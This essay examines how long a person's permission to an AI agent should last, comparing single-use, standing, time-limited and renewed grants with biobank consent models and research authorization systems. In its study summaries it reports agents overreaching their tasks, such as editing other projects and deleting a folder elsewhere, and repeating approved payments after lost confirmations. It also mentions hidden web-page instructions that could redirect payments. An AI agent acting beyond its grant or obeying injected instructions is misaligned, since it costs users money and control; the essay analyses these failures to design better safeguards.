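# How Long a Person's Authorization to an AI Agent Should Last

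## What an authorization contains and why its duration matters

An AI agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, connected to software tools that let it take actions such as sending an email, editing a file or paying for a hotel room. The person it acts for is called the principal, and the permission that person gives it is called an authorization, or grant. Every grant has a scope (the actions, resources and amounts it covers) and a duration. A grant can end after one action or task, when the principal withdraws it, on a set date, or as soon as the principal stops renewing it.

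Researchers have studied how people set permissions more than how permissions end. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems for agents and found only six that clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it.

A person might have an AI assistant that handles their email, calendar and travel bookings. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) points out that people already connect AI systems to their calendars. The person asks the assistant to book a flight and two hotel nights for a conference in Vienna. To do that, it has to read the invitation in the inbox, check the calendar, charge a card and send an acceptance. Which of these may it do next month, for a different trip, without asking?

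### What a grant has to specify

*Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on software proxies that act inside people's online accounts, lists what users should know: which proxy they are authorizing, which data it sees, how long its access lasts, which actions it may take, and which actions need a separate confirmation. For the travel assistant, a grant might read: "Until 30 June, this assistant may read my inbox and calendar and book flights and hotels up to $900 a trip, but it must check with me before it writes to anyone outside my company."

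Some of these blanks are hard to fill in. The granter can be hard to identify because the user who asked, the model that picks the action, the software that holds the keys and the service that receives the request can be four different parties. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats the human as the source of legitimate authority, to whom every later action should trace back. The assistant may also hand the hotel search to a second agent. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) models delegation as a contract between a human and an agent, and it allows the agent to pass a portion of its authority to another agent.

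"This assistant" can also change, because its instructions, tools and add-on skills can all change after the principal authorizes it. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) addresses this problem by proposing that a grant set an outer limit on the agent's authority, called an authority ceiling. The agent's working authority can rise and fall beneath that ceiling as the task proceeds, but only a fresh grant from the principal can raise the ceiling itself, however good the agent's track record.

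An authorization also has a scope, which existing systems usually express in developers' units, such as tools, arguments and resources. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) instead words permissions by everyday consequence: spending, sending, deleting and accessing private information. These categories suit a travel assistant better than a list of function calls does. But even a well-worded scope tends to be wider than the task. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners. One had given an agent access to a whole workspace while asking it to change one project, and the agent changed others as well. This is overreach, an action beyond the assigned task, and a check against the granted scope would have allowed it.

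An authorization also needs to specify how it ends. It can expire on its own, or the principal can revoke it early. *Delegation Rights* says revocation should invalidate the proxy's active keys, stop pending automated work and, where applicable, trigger deletion of the data, all without closing the principal's account.

### Keys that outlive the permission

A credential, or token, is the technical key that lets software act on an account. Its lifetime is separate from the lifetime of the human permission behind it.

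Suppose the assistant holds an airline token that works for 90 days. It books the Vienna flight on the first day, and on the third day the organizers cancel the conference. The token will still open the account for another 87 days, although the task is over and the principal no longer wants to fly. Surapani and colleagues note that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that delegation needs both a scope that a service can verify and rules for maintaining that scope as the work changes.

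Revoking an assistant's token may not stop work it has already queued. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes such a case. In a travel version of the case, the assistant puts a hotel room on hold and sends a job to a remote queue to confirm it. The principal then cancels the task, the token is revoked, and the assistant's program shuts down. All three steps succeed, but the queue had already accepted the job, so a remote worker can still turn the hold into a paid booking.

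In Zhu and Wang's test suite, a late effect of this sort got through in two runs that relied on cancellation alone and in one that retired the grant only at its source. Two runs that also put a barrier at the receiving service blocked it. These few constructed cases show that the gap exists, but not how often it leads to an unwanted hotel charge.

A permission can also be designed to outlast the keys used to act on it. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes such a design for agents that work on a schedule. The owner signs a long-lived grant that names the agent, its maximum scope, its schedule and a hard expiry date. The grant cannot be used by itself. Before each run, such as a fare check every Monday, the system derives a new short-lived key from the grant for that run. Kaul and colleagues have not yet published test results. If the design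 works as intended, it limits the harm a stolen key can do. It does not shorten the permission, because from the principal's point of view, a one-hour token that renews itself every hour without anyone's approval amounts to a standing permission.

### Once, for this session, always

Coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's machine, show the programmer a choice of how long an authorization lasts. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 production agent systems and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent is running.

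Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes the options most plainly. "Allow once" permits a single call, "Allow for session" skips further prompts for that tool in the current chat, and "Always allow" ends the prompts for it on that machine. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*, for Microsoft's code editor, describes nearly the same options. *Configure permissions*, for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, lists a single "don't ask again" option that is permanent within a project for shell commands but lasts only until the session ends for file edits.

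| Product | One use | Until the session ends | Until the user withdraws it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake | "Allow once" | "Allow for session" | "Always allow" |
| VS Code | "Allow Once" | "in this Session" | "Always Allow" |
| Claude Code | "Yes" | "don't ask again" (file edits) | "don't ask again" (shell commands) |

How long an approval lasts is independent of how much it covers, so a very narrow approval can last for years and a broad one can expire within hours. VS Code's *Explore Agentic Development* describes two separate choices. The user approves an exact command, a command prefix or all commands, and then chooses whether the approval applies for this session, in this workspace or always. The second choice is confusingly labeled "scope", which elsewhere means breadth.

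A permission granted for a "session" can also lack a real end date. Michael and Roesner tried Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, in May and June 2026. New sessions started without the old permissions, but earlier sessions stayed in the app's history and kept their permissions when the user reopened them. The researchers found no way to withdraw file access inside the app, so users had to rely on the operating system's controls, where available, or uninstall the app.

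### Four durations for one assistant

The travel assistant could hold its authority on any of these terms:

- Single-use authorization covers one action or one task and then lapses. "Book the Vienna trip" is a grant for one task, and once the assistant has booked the trip it needs a new yes for the next one. A stricter version covers one action, so that the flight, the hotel and the acceptance email each need their own approval.
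- Standing authorization covers a whole class of future actions until the principal withdraws it. "Handle my travel from now on" is a standing grant. The principal answers one question, and every later booking rests on that answer.
- Time-limited authorization ends at a set date, after a set number of uses, or after a stretch without use. "Handle my travel until 30 June" qualifies, and so does "for the next five trips".
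- Renewed authorization survives only if the principal confirms it again, at intervals or when something relevant changes. "Handle my travel, but check with me every three months, and whenever you get a new tool. If I don't answer, stop."

A time-limited grant and a renewable one can look alike, since both end if the principal does nothing. But the principal expects the time-limited grant to end and the renewable one to continue. For a renewable grant, the software has to ask the principal at each renewal whether to continue.

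A person can set a different duration for each permission. They might give the assistant standing permission to read the calendar, permission until June to hold hotel rooms, and single-use permission for each payment. The coding menus cover only part of this range. "Once" is single-use, "always" is standing, and "for this session" is a time limit set by an event rather than a date. No option in the table ends on a calendar date, and none requires the user to reconfirm it to keep it in force.

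"One-time" can describe either the shortest permission on offer or the longest, an ambiguity that "single-use" and "standing" avoid. In biobank papers, "one-time consent" usually means that researchers ask a person once and rely on the answer for many uses. In agent software, a "one-time approval" is often good for one use. Claude Code's documentation uses the phrase that way for prompts that have no "don't ask again" option, and VS Code's *Use tools with agents* gives "Allow Once" as its example. The agent literature isn't consistent, however. Michael and Roesner write of a "one-time decision" when they criticize systems that apply a single answer to all future circumstances.

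### The same choice in a biobank

A biobank stores human samples, such as blood or tissue, usually with health data, for researchers to use in later studies. Often nobody can describe those studies when the donor gives the sample. *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* (Wiertz and Boldt, 2022) sets out the ways of asking donors for permission.

Under study-specific consent, the traditional rule in medical research, researchers explain each study to participants and ask their permission before it starts. Under broad consent, participants agree once to future studies whose details are still unknown, based on the studies' general aims, common risks and the guidelines they must all follow. Dynamic consent uses an online platform where participants receive ongoing information and can give or revise their permissions.

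Tiered consent and meta consent are hybrids. Tiered consent lets the donor choose at the outset how broad the permission will be, for instance which types of disease it covers or whether other institutions may have the data. Meta consent lets the donor decide, for each area of research, whether to answer for each study separately or once for all studies in that area, and change that choice at any time.

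Biobanks moved away from asking donors before every study for practical reasons. Wiertz and Boldt write that contacting every donor each time is burdensome and sometimes impossible, and that insisting on it would severely constrain research. The travel assistant's principal is in a similar position to the donor. Both agree to something open-ended, and others act on that agreement later without the person present. The donor may have given blood ten years before a laboratory abroad wants it, and the principal may be asleep when the airline cancels a connection and the assistant has to pick a new one.

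Study-specific consent thus roughly corresponds to single-use authorization, and broad consent to standing authorization. Dynamic consent only partly matches renewed authorization, because its platform can handle study-by-study requests as well as a broad yes that the donor may later change. Biobanks have decades of experience with this choice, and there are studies of the people who made it. There are several reasons to be careful about applying the results to AI agents, including that a stored sample doesn't act on its own.

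### What the choice turns on

Much of the disagreement between the four durations comes down to three questions of fact.

How long an authorization should last depends partly on how many requests people will tolerate. Single-use authorization gives the principal a say over every booking, but only if the principal reads the requests. Wiertz and Boldt report a worry about "consent fatigue", in which people who repeatedly face similar requests stop paying attention and agree out of habit. The case for asking every time is much weaker if this happens after three requests than if it happens after three hundred. Renewal depends on the same number, though it involves fewer requests.

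Duration also matters because of what people understand when they authorize an agent and what they remember afterwards. A standing grant relies almost entirely on the principal understanding, when giving it, everything that "handle my travel" will include, even the assistant reading the whole inbox to find an itinerary. The right to withdraw is of little use to someone who has forgotten that the grant exists, but an expiry date ends the grant whether or not they remember it.

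The remaining question is how much changes after the grant. Drift, the gap between what the principal agreed to and what is happening now, can start on either side. The principal may change jobs and no longer want an assistant in the old mailbox, or the assistant may acquire a tool that nobody had in mind when the grant was made. Jenkins and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of 30 experts in Valencia in March 2026, list a closely related problem as open research. They ask when an agent can be certified once, when it needs continuous assurance, and what should happen to oversight after an update or a connection to new tools. Expiry dates and renewals mostly interrupt people for nothing if drift is slow, but if it is fast, a standing grant will soon cover bookings that the principal would have refused.

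## The case for permission that covers one action or one task

Single-use authorization is easier to judge than general permission because the principal can see exactly what the assistant will do. If the assistant asks to pay a hotel $310 for two nights from 4 May, the principal can compare the dates with the calendar and the price with the budget, and decide in a few seconds. A general request to use the principal's card is much harder to judge, because the right answer depends on what the assistant buys. Single-use authorization also can't become outdated, because it has no further effect once the payment has gone through.

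*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument against the way web services authorize agents today. The OAuth standard lets a program act on a person's account with another service without learning the password. Under OAuth, a bank can ask only whether the agent may make transfers, so someone who wants to send $100 to Bob must either let the agent send any amount to anyone or give up on the task. A spending limit doesn't fix this, because a $500 cap would still let an agent told to pay $100 pay $499. Sharma and colleagues prefer an arrangement like escrow in a house purchase. The buyer signs one contract, the escrow company makes the payments it calls for, and after closing the company has no authority to wire anything more.

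### Least privilege and study-specific consent

Computer security has a long-standing principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions it needs for its job. People usually use it to limit which permissions a program gets, but it also applies to how long the program keeps them. For example, after an assistant has paid for a hotel, it no longer needs permission to charge the card.

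Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, recommend that an agent doing high-stakes work get access when it needs it, only for the length of the task, and where appropriate only after a human approves. They are worried about the "confused deputy", a program with valid credentials that an outsider tricks into misusing them. A hotel's web page might contain hidden instructions to send money elsewhere, but an assistant with no current permission to pay would have to ask the principal first. They would still give agents standing permission for routine tasks that are easy to undo.

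Medical ethics also offers arguments for asking each time. Wiertz and Boldt explain that defenders of study-specific consent value it because participants know what they are agreeing to and can take an informed position on it. *Biobanks and the right to control* adds that broad consent, whether or not it counts as informed, gives donors less control over the use of their samples than consent to each project does.

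Critics reply that the main risk to a biobank donor is a leak of personal data. That risk depends much more on how well the biobank protects its records than on which study uses them, so a donor learns little about it from the details of a study. Wiertz and Boldt accept the point about leaks but argue that self-determination also includes choosing which research to support.

The critics' argument is weaker for AI agents because much of the risk in a payment depends on its amount and recipient, and a single-use request shows both. The argument still applies to risks such as a leak of the user's inbox, which depends on how secure the assistant is, regardless of which trip it is booking.

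### From proposal to spent permission

*Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026) sets out most of the mechanism. It is a working proposal drafted for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and its March 2026 version was due to expire that September. In its example, a shopper tells an agent to "Add something cheap to cart on Nov 11 night."

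1. The agent turns the instruction into a proposed rule, which here allows transactions of up to $50.
2. An authorization server, separate from the agent, displays the proposal on a page that it controls. The shopper sees "items under $50", the name of the promotion and an end time of 23:59, and so learns how the agent understood "cheap".
3. The shopper approves. The server signs a record of what it displayed, what the shopper clicked and when, and issues a token tied to the rule.
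4. The agent presents the token to the shop, which checks the request against the rule and then carries it out or refuses.

A true single-use grant needs a fifth step, in which the permission ends after use. The draft doesn't require one, and its example is a short time-limited grant with a narrow scope. The token in the example works for about thirteen and a half hours, and the rule limits the size of each transaction but not the number of transactions. An agent could add twenty items at $49 each without breaking it.

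Single-use tokens alone don't ensure that a permission ends after one action. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with approval for one $500 transfer. The transfer succeeds, but the confirmation message gets lost, so the agent asks again. If the server tracks only which tokens have been used, it will issue a new one, and the agent will transfer a second $500 under the same approval.

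Xu and colleagues tested three families of models on 282 high-risk actions, leaving the outcome of each action uncertain in one of four ways. Across 10,152 runs, the agents proposed an equivalent action again 39.8% of the time. The rate was 58% when the confirmation got lost and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. The rate for ordinary bookings is probably much lower, because every run included an uncertain outcome. But lost confirmations and timeouts do happen, and single-use permission should prevent the duplicate hotel payments they can cause.

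Their remedy, called CapLease, keeps a lasting record of the principal's confirmation, including the exact action and how many times it may run. A replacement token draws on the same count as the original. CapLease let no duplicates through in the main tests, but it relies on two things outside the record itself:

- The receiving service has to recognize a retry as the same payment. If it doesn't, it can still charge the card twice.
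- The software has to recognize two differently written requests as the same action. In a test on 324 matching pairs, 13.9% slipped past until the researchers added comparison rules for each tool, which cut the figure to 0.9%.

### Counting the requests for one trip

An approval can cover one action, one task or a fixed number of uses. The Vienna trip, for example, might take ten steps. The assistant reads the invitation, checks the calendar, searches for flights, books one, searches for hotels, books one, buys an airport train ticket for each direction, emails an acceptance and adds the trip to the calendar.

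| What needs approval | Requests for Vienna | Requests for twelve such trips |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 10 | 120 |
| Only actions that spend, send or change something | 6 | 72 |
| The same, with one approval for both train tickets | 5 | 60 |
| The whole task | 1 | 12 |

Few people would want the first row, since having to approve a flight search protects the user from almost nothing. The system in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which runs scientific computing jobs, uses something close to the second row. Its agents edit files in the user's project without asking, but need approval for every job they submit. They also have to ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because an agent could otherwise change its own permission settings.

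The third row limits permission to a set number of uses. Xu and colleagues tested approvals that allowed the exact same action one, two, five or ten times, and found no case of an agent exceeding the limit. This kind of approval suits buying two identical train tickets. "Book my next five trips" is different because it leaves the destinations and prices open.

Approving the whole task at once requires the fewest requests, but that single request has to include much more information. Wang and colleagues found several designs between approving each action and approving the whole task. IsolateGPT, a research system, groups related actions into one decision. Devin, a coding agent, asks for approval of its plan and again when its code changes are ready for review. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets users edit an action before approving it, so they could change a hotel booking from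 two nights to three without starting over.

### Using the task itself as the authorization

Sharma and colleagues' system, Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization (PAuth), treats the user's written instruction as the permission. The user signs the text, and each service involved receives a copy. A language model at each service translates the text into short code. Ordinary software then uses that code to work out the exact call the service should expect.

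In their main example, a user asks the agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. Citi reports a balance of $1,200 and signs the figure so the agent can't alter it. Chase divides by four and accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user whether to allow it. The user doesn't have to approve the $300 payment separately, even though the instruction didn't include that amount.

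A test of PAuth covered 100 tasks and 634 calls that departed from them. When the instructions were complete, all 100 tasks ran without further questions, and PAuth stopped all 634 wrong calls and asked the user about them. Since 44 of the tasks needed at least three calls and 26 needed at least five, PAuth saved a good number of prompts compared with asking before every call.

With the tasks' original wording, only 71 of the 100 ran without a further question. The other 29 were vague or referred to information stored elsewhere. One asked the agent to add a new colleague to the "necessary channels" without saying which ones. People often write this way, so 71 is probably a better guide to daily use than 100, and even 71 may be too high because the benchmark's tasks are fairly tidy.

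Sharma and colleagues say that PAuth leaves no permission behind after the task. That depends partly on the services stopping an agent from replaying an approved call in another session. The wrong calls in the test changed a value, used an unneeded tool or skipped a condition. Sending a correct payment twice is a different failure, which Xu and colleagues studied.

PAuth also reduces privacy, because every service involved sees the full instruction. An airline that has to verify "book my flight and hotel for the Vienna conference, then tell Anna I'm coming" also learns about the hotel and Anna.

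### Where one task ends

Per-task permission is only as precise as the definition of the task, and tasks often have no natural boundary. If a person tells an agent to "book the Vienna trip," it is unclear whether the agent may also buy travel insurance, book a new flight if the airline cancels the first one, or make a dinner reservation with a client.

Biobanks have the same difficulty with studies. According to *Legal & ethical compliance when sharing biospecimen*, research rarely comes in clearly defined modules, so it is hard to tell when a project has changed enough to need new consent. The paper concludes that a biobank needs an independent ethics board whichever form of consent it uses.

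Someone also has to decide what an agent's permission covers. In the experiments in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), people did this in advance, using a reviewed file that listed the permitted actions and resources for each task. The model could not add to the list. That is a sound way to run an experiment, but people will not write such a file before each business trip. In PAuth, a model at each service decides. Under the draft by Liu and colleagues, the agent proposes the limits and the person sees them before agreeing.

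Sharma and colleagues treat vague instructions as a separate problem from authorization. They suggest that the agent restate the task before it starts. For Vienna, the assistant might write: "One return flight, two hotel nights, two train tickets and an acceptance email, for no more than $900 in total. No insurance." Anything else would need new approval. The boundary of the permission is still somewhat arbitrary, but the principal has at least seen it. This protection depends on the principal reading the restatement carefully, which PAuth's security model also assumes.

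### When asking each time goes wrong

The principal may not be available to answer an approval request. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for company AI systems, ends the action or puts it on hold when the request times out. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a later IETF draft, allows the request to go to a separate device, such as a phone. Neither helps much if the airline cancels a connection at 3 a.m. and other passengers take the remaining seats while the principal sleeps.

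A task grant can cover some problems in advance, with an instruction such as "If the airline cancels, take the next flight that day for up to $200 extra." PAuth can handle conditional instructions. But the principal has to foresee the problem. Otherwise, an agent with single-use permission does nothing by default, which is fine if it only misses a discount but expensive if the principal misses a flight.

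Steps that look acceptable one at a time can also add up to a bad result. Suppose the principal approves a non-refundable flight on Monday. On Tuesday the only available hotel is an hour from the conference, and the principal approves that too, since the flight is already paid for. If the principal had seen both bookings together, they might have chosen different dates. An attacker can exploit the same weakness. Tomašev and colleagues warn that someone can split a harmful goal into harmless-looking pieces, so that the aim becomes visible only when the results are combined.

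This is a good reason to prefer per-task over per-action approval for tasks with connected parts. The principal sees the whole plan, and a budget can apply to the total. But per-task approval doesn't help with sums across tasks. Twelve trips at just under $900 each come to nearly $10,800, and no single request would show that total.

Recurring work is the hardest case for single-use permission. If the assistant buys the same train ticket every Monday, the principal answers the same question 52 times a year. The later draft by Liu and colleagues lets a user who is already signed in skip the login and confirm only the operation, which makes each request quicker but doesn't reduce the number of requests. The argument for asking each time was that the details help the principal decide, but here the details never change. After the first few Mondays, the question is useful only when the principal's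 plans have changed.

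## The case for broad permission until it is withdrawn

A principal who gives a standing authorization answers the question about the Monday train ticket only once, but agrees to purchases they haven't seen. Research ethicists have debated the worth of such agreements for decades, because a donor who gives blood for "future research" hasn't seen the research either.

Defenders of broad consent reply that the donor knowingly agrees to a set of rules on which kinds of research the biobank allows, who checks each project and how the donor can leave. Bruns and Winkler (2024), in *Dynamic consent*, describe this as consent to a "framework for future research of certain types", quoting *Broad consent versus dynamic consent in biobank research* (Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg, 2013). Similarly, a principal who authorizes an agent to book "my work trips, economy class, up to $900 each" knows a good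 deal about what the agent will book without knowing any of the destinations.

### One careful agreement instead of many quick ones

Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues (2019), in *Broad consent for biobanks is best*, think critics use the wrong yardstick when they compare broad consent with consent to each study. A biobank may supply dozens or hundreds of projects a year and keep samples for decades. They propose three criteria for judging any consent model in that setting:

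- Information: people learn about the relevant risks and benefits, especially the risk of a data leak.
- Value: people can judge whether the research fits their personal values, and decide on that basis.
- Duration: protection lasts as long as participation does, with a real chance to reconsider and a right to withdraw that works.

Broad consent can inform donors well, because the risk of a leak depends mostly on how the biobank is run. Asking only once also makes it practical for a staff member to explain the request in private and without time pressure, whereas a request on a phone might reach the donor with a relative looking over their shoulder. AI agents share this advantage only if their makers provide a similar explanation when asking for broad permission. An "always allow" button that takes one click in the middle of a task grants that permission without the explanation that is supposed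 to justify it.

Mikkelsen and colleagues concede that ordinary broad consent fails on value and duration. They imagine a woman who agrees to cancer research and assumes it won't involve cloning human tissue. Years later, cloning becomes an important technique in one type of cancer research, and the biobank supplies her sample because it has no record of her assumption. They use the example against tiered consent, but it counts equally against broad consent.

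Mikkelsen and colleagues propose two repairs. First, someone has to check every new project against the scope of the original consent, as a separate step. This requires a consent form that names the biobank's core values and any research it excludes. Second, the biobank has to send participants regular news, perhaps once a year, about recent results, newly approved studies and future plans. If the biobank stops sending news, the consent is no longer valid. They considered having the biobank send news only after important changes, but then it would have to guess what its participants find important.

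The repairs have costs, as their proponents admit. Some donors will still end up in research they would have refused, and a clearly drawn scope will rule out some studies that donors would have accepted. Donors may also tire of the updates, but they can ignore an update and stay enrolled, whereas a request for consent needs an answer.

### Whether more choices give more control

Bruns and Winkler respond to the view that asking donors about every study through an online platform shows them more respect than broad consent does. One version holds that broad consent can't be properly informed. If that were so, they point out, a biobank would have to refuse it even from donors who want to give it. They cite a survey of German cancer patients in which most preferred broad consent to study-specific consent, the least accepted model.

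They also distinguish telling donors about each study from asking their permission for it. A biobank can announce every project and let donors withdraw if they dislike what they read. The distinction carries over well to agents, since an assistant can report every booking without asking for approval each time.

The other version is about control, where Bruns and Winkler are less convincing. They describe a fictional donor, Melvin, who accepts study A and rejects study B. He may have pressed the wrong button, decided on a whim, or preferred A because its leader seemed to be a man. They argue that respect for autonomy doesn't require anyone to act on choices like these. But donating is voluntary, and people can usually decline to give for a bad reason or for none. The argument fits agents even less well. A principal is entitled to reject a hotel because of its carpet, since they are the one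 paying for the room and sleeping in it.

Bruns and Winkler add that asking donors to consent to each study would often give them a trivial choice between similar projects. But the hotels and flights an agent chooses between differ in ways that people care about. The case for giving an agent standing permission therefore has to rest on the effort it saves and the principal's understanding of the rules, not on the individual choices being unimportant.

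Their argument also leads them to welcome opt-out rules for health data, under which researchers may use a person's data unless that person objects. Most principals would not want to extend such rules to AI agents, because an assistant could then start booking trips just because its owner had never objected.

### What the defence depends on

The defence of broad consent relies on four conditions, and each has a counterpart for an agent.

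| Condition | In a biobank | For a travel assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A limited purpose | Named fields of research, with exclusions | Work trips in Europe, up to $900 each |
| An independent check | A committee compares each project with the consent | Software outside the agent compares each action with the grant |
| Notice of major changes | Regular news about studies and plans | A list of bookings, and a message when the assistant gets a new tool |
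| A working way out | The biobank stops releasing the donor's data | Keys, queued jobs and other agents all stop |

*Reconsidering Open-Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* describes how an ethics committee usually checks whether each application stays within what participants agreed to. *Legal & ethical compliance when sharing biospecimen* adds that the organization behind the collection must remain in place, and that new research must not change its overall aims or governance.

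Losing one condition weakens the others. A committee can't judge whether a project fits the stated purpose if that purpose excludes nothing. Donors who are told about a change can't act on it unless they can withdraw, and a right to withdraw does little for them if they never hear about the change. Without an independent check, the people who want to use the samples also decide what the donor meant. Honest managers with narrow rules might still decide well, but the donor would then be trusting the managers, whereas the argument for broad permission was that the donor had agreed to a framework.

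### LifeGene and the missing purpose

LifeGene, a Swedish biobank, shows what can happen when the purpose is too open. Six universities, led by Karolinska Institutet, planned to follow up to half a million Swedes from childhood into adulthood. Participants agreed to give blood and urine and to let LifeGene see their medical records and national health register data. Researchers who wanted the data would need approval from LifeGene and an independent ethics board, and participants could leave at any time.

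In December 2011 the Swedish Data Inspection Board ordered Karolinska Institutet to stop collecting and processing the data it was gathering for "future research". Utbildningsdepartementet's *Förslag till förordning om register för viss befolkningsbaserad forskning* (2012), a memo from Sweden's education ministry, summarizes the board's reasoning. The board found that this purpose was not specific enough under the Personal Data Act. It also found that participants could not have given valid consent, because people must know the purpose before they consent. The board thought the issue was important enough for politicians to settle.

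The board's later decision, Datainspektionen's *Tillsyn enligt personuppgiftslagen (1998:204)* (2015), dates the original LifeGene ruling to 19 December 2011, and that ruling applied an act already in force. *Dynamic Consent* (Budin-Ljøsne, Teare and colleagues, 2017) instead places the suspension in 2013 and links it to forthcoming regulation. The confusion may come from the special law that allowed LifeGene to operate, which took effect on 1 December 2013.

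Karolinska Institutet's president called the ruling "a devastating blow for medical research" in Science Business' *Karolinska appeals data protection ruling on LifeGene project* (2012). The institute appealed, but funders held back and it paused LifeGene. Uppsala University's Ethics Blog objected that the whole point of such a biobank is to serve projects that nobody has designed yet. That is true, but a biobank can still tell people which fields those projects will come from.

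The special law did roughly this. It allowed registers for research on how heredity and environment affect health, required explicit consent, and had an expiry date, which parliament extended more than once. Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om fortsatt giltighet av lagen (2013:794) om vissa register för forskning* (2023) records the extension to the end of 2024.

The new law did not make the consent of people who had already joined valid. Karolinska Institutet had emailed them in December 2013, but in 2015 Datainspektionen found that they had neither received full information nor given the consent the law required. A brochure said only that LifeGene would keep their data "for a long time". The material explained that LifeGene coded the data, but not that it might in some circumstances release the key to the code. Datainspektionen ordered the institute to inform these participants again and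 obtain their explicit consent. It expected the institute to delete the data of anyone who read the new information and did not agree.

Regeringen's *Långsiktig reglering av vissa forskningsdatabaser* (2024) is a government bill setting out Sweden's longer-term answer, a law starting in January 2025. The law lets universities collect data for projects that don't exist yet, but only within research fields set for each database, and it keeps ethical review of individual projects. According to Utbildningsutskottet's *Långsiktig reglering av vissa forskningsdatabaser*, the parliamentary committee report on the bill, people still have to agree to take part, but the legal basis for using their data is the public interest. Sweden therefore kept broad consent but used legislation to cover part of what the consent form had failed to cover.

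### "Always allow" without a purpose

Stored "always allow" rules for agents often have LifeGene's original flaw, because they name a tool but not its purpose. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. A user permanently allows a file-search tool so that the agent can find prices in a sales folder, and the same rule later lets the agent search the user's entire home directory. Some products can make such a rule apply only in one project, but that doesn't restrict where the tool can search.

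They also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers, with 1,435 tool calls. By their definition, 291 of these calls went beyond what the user had approved earlier. In one session, an agent that had been working in one project deleted a folder in another.

A permanent approval for the whole tool caught none of the 291 calls, because such a rule ignores the details of a call. Claude Code's Auto mode, in which a model judges whether each action looks risky, caught six, though it addresses a different problem. Most of the calls looked harmless on their own, and many may well have been. Still, about one call in five fell outside anything the user had considered, and the permanent approval allowed them all.

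### How Conleash reuses an approval

Li and colleagues built a system called Conleash that keeps standing approvals but limits what each one covers. It describes every tool call in four parts: where the data comes from (l_i), where it goes (l_o), whether it is sensitive (τ), and what the call does (E), such as reading, writing, deleting or running code. An earlier approval, marked here with a prime, covers a new call only if it is at least as broad on all four:

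l_i ⊑ l_i′ and l_o ⊑ l_o′ and τ ⊑ τ′ and E ⊑ E′

The symbol ⊑ means "falls within". A single file falls within its folder, and permission to read falls within permission to read and write. In the sales example, the process runs like this:

1. The agent asks to search the sales folder. No rule covers the search, so Conleash asks the user and offers approvals of different breadths, such as one file or the whole folder.
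2. The user chooses the folder, and Conleash saves a rule that allows reading there.
3. Later searches in that folder run without a prompt.
4. A search of the home directory exceeds the approved source, and deleting a file in the sales folder exceeds the approved effect. Either one brings a new question, and the answer can become another reusable rule.

Users can also write standing policies in plain language, such as "never send files outside the project folder to external recipients". These override any approval. Conleash tracks sensitive data as the agent transforms it, so the agent can't get around the policy by compressing a file before emailing it.

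Li and colleagues tested Conleash on 984 sequences of tool calls that a language model generated from the descriptions of real tools. It let through 98.3% of the harmless calls without a prompt and caught 99.4% of those that went too far. On the developers' real sessions, it caught 278 of the 291. In a small user study, 15 of the 16 people preferred it to ordinary tool-level prompts.

Conleash did less well with the plain-language policies. It blocked 86.4% of the sequences that broke a policy when the agent used one tool server, and 73.9% when the agent used several. Its rule language couldn't express "never add external attendees to calendar events" because it couldn't distinguish internal addresses from external ones. The rule language can't express "allow for today" either. Conleash also depends on a language model to describe each call correctly before ordinary software applies the rules.

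None of the four parts is a price, so a $300 hotel and a $3,000 hotel could look the same to a travel assistant, and the principal would need to set a separate spending cap. Conleash checks whether an action stays within the stated scope, which is part of an ethics committee's job. It can't detect an unstated assumption like the one that caused the problem in the tissue-cloning example.

### What a principal has to cancel

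A standing authorization has no end date, so the principal's protection depends heavily on revocation. MCP provides no way to revoke a permission and leaves that to the application the person is using. When the principal tells the travel assistant to stop, the application has to deal with the keys, pending work and saved data that *Delegation Rights* lists. It also has to delete the stored rule that approves new bookings and withdraw any authority the assistant has passed to other agents.

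A user can easily delete the rule if the application has a screen for it, but getting word of the change to other agents is harder. Jenkins and colleagues warn that if a user revokes consent partway through a task, another agent may carry on as though the consent still held.

One solution is to notify every agent and service that received some of the authority. That requires a complete record of the recipients, and the message may arrive late. Alternatively, each recipient can check that the original grant is still valid before it acts. This adds a delay and requires outside companies to cooperate, but a service that gets no answer can refuse to act.

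Short-lived keys offer a compromise. The design by Kaul and colleagues creates a new key for each scheduled run. Revoking the grant should prevent new keys, so an agent could continue only until its current key expires. But an airline or hotel may already have accepted a job, so Zhu and Wang put a further barrier at the receiving service.

Jenkins and colleagues point out that an agent's stored experiences are hard to separate from the information it needs to keep working. For example, an assistant might delete its owner's itinerary for a trip to Vienna but keep a note, learned from that trip, that the owner prefers late flights.

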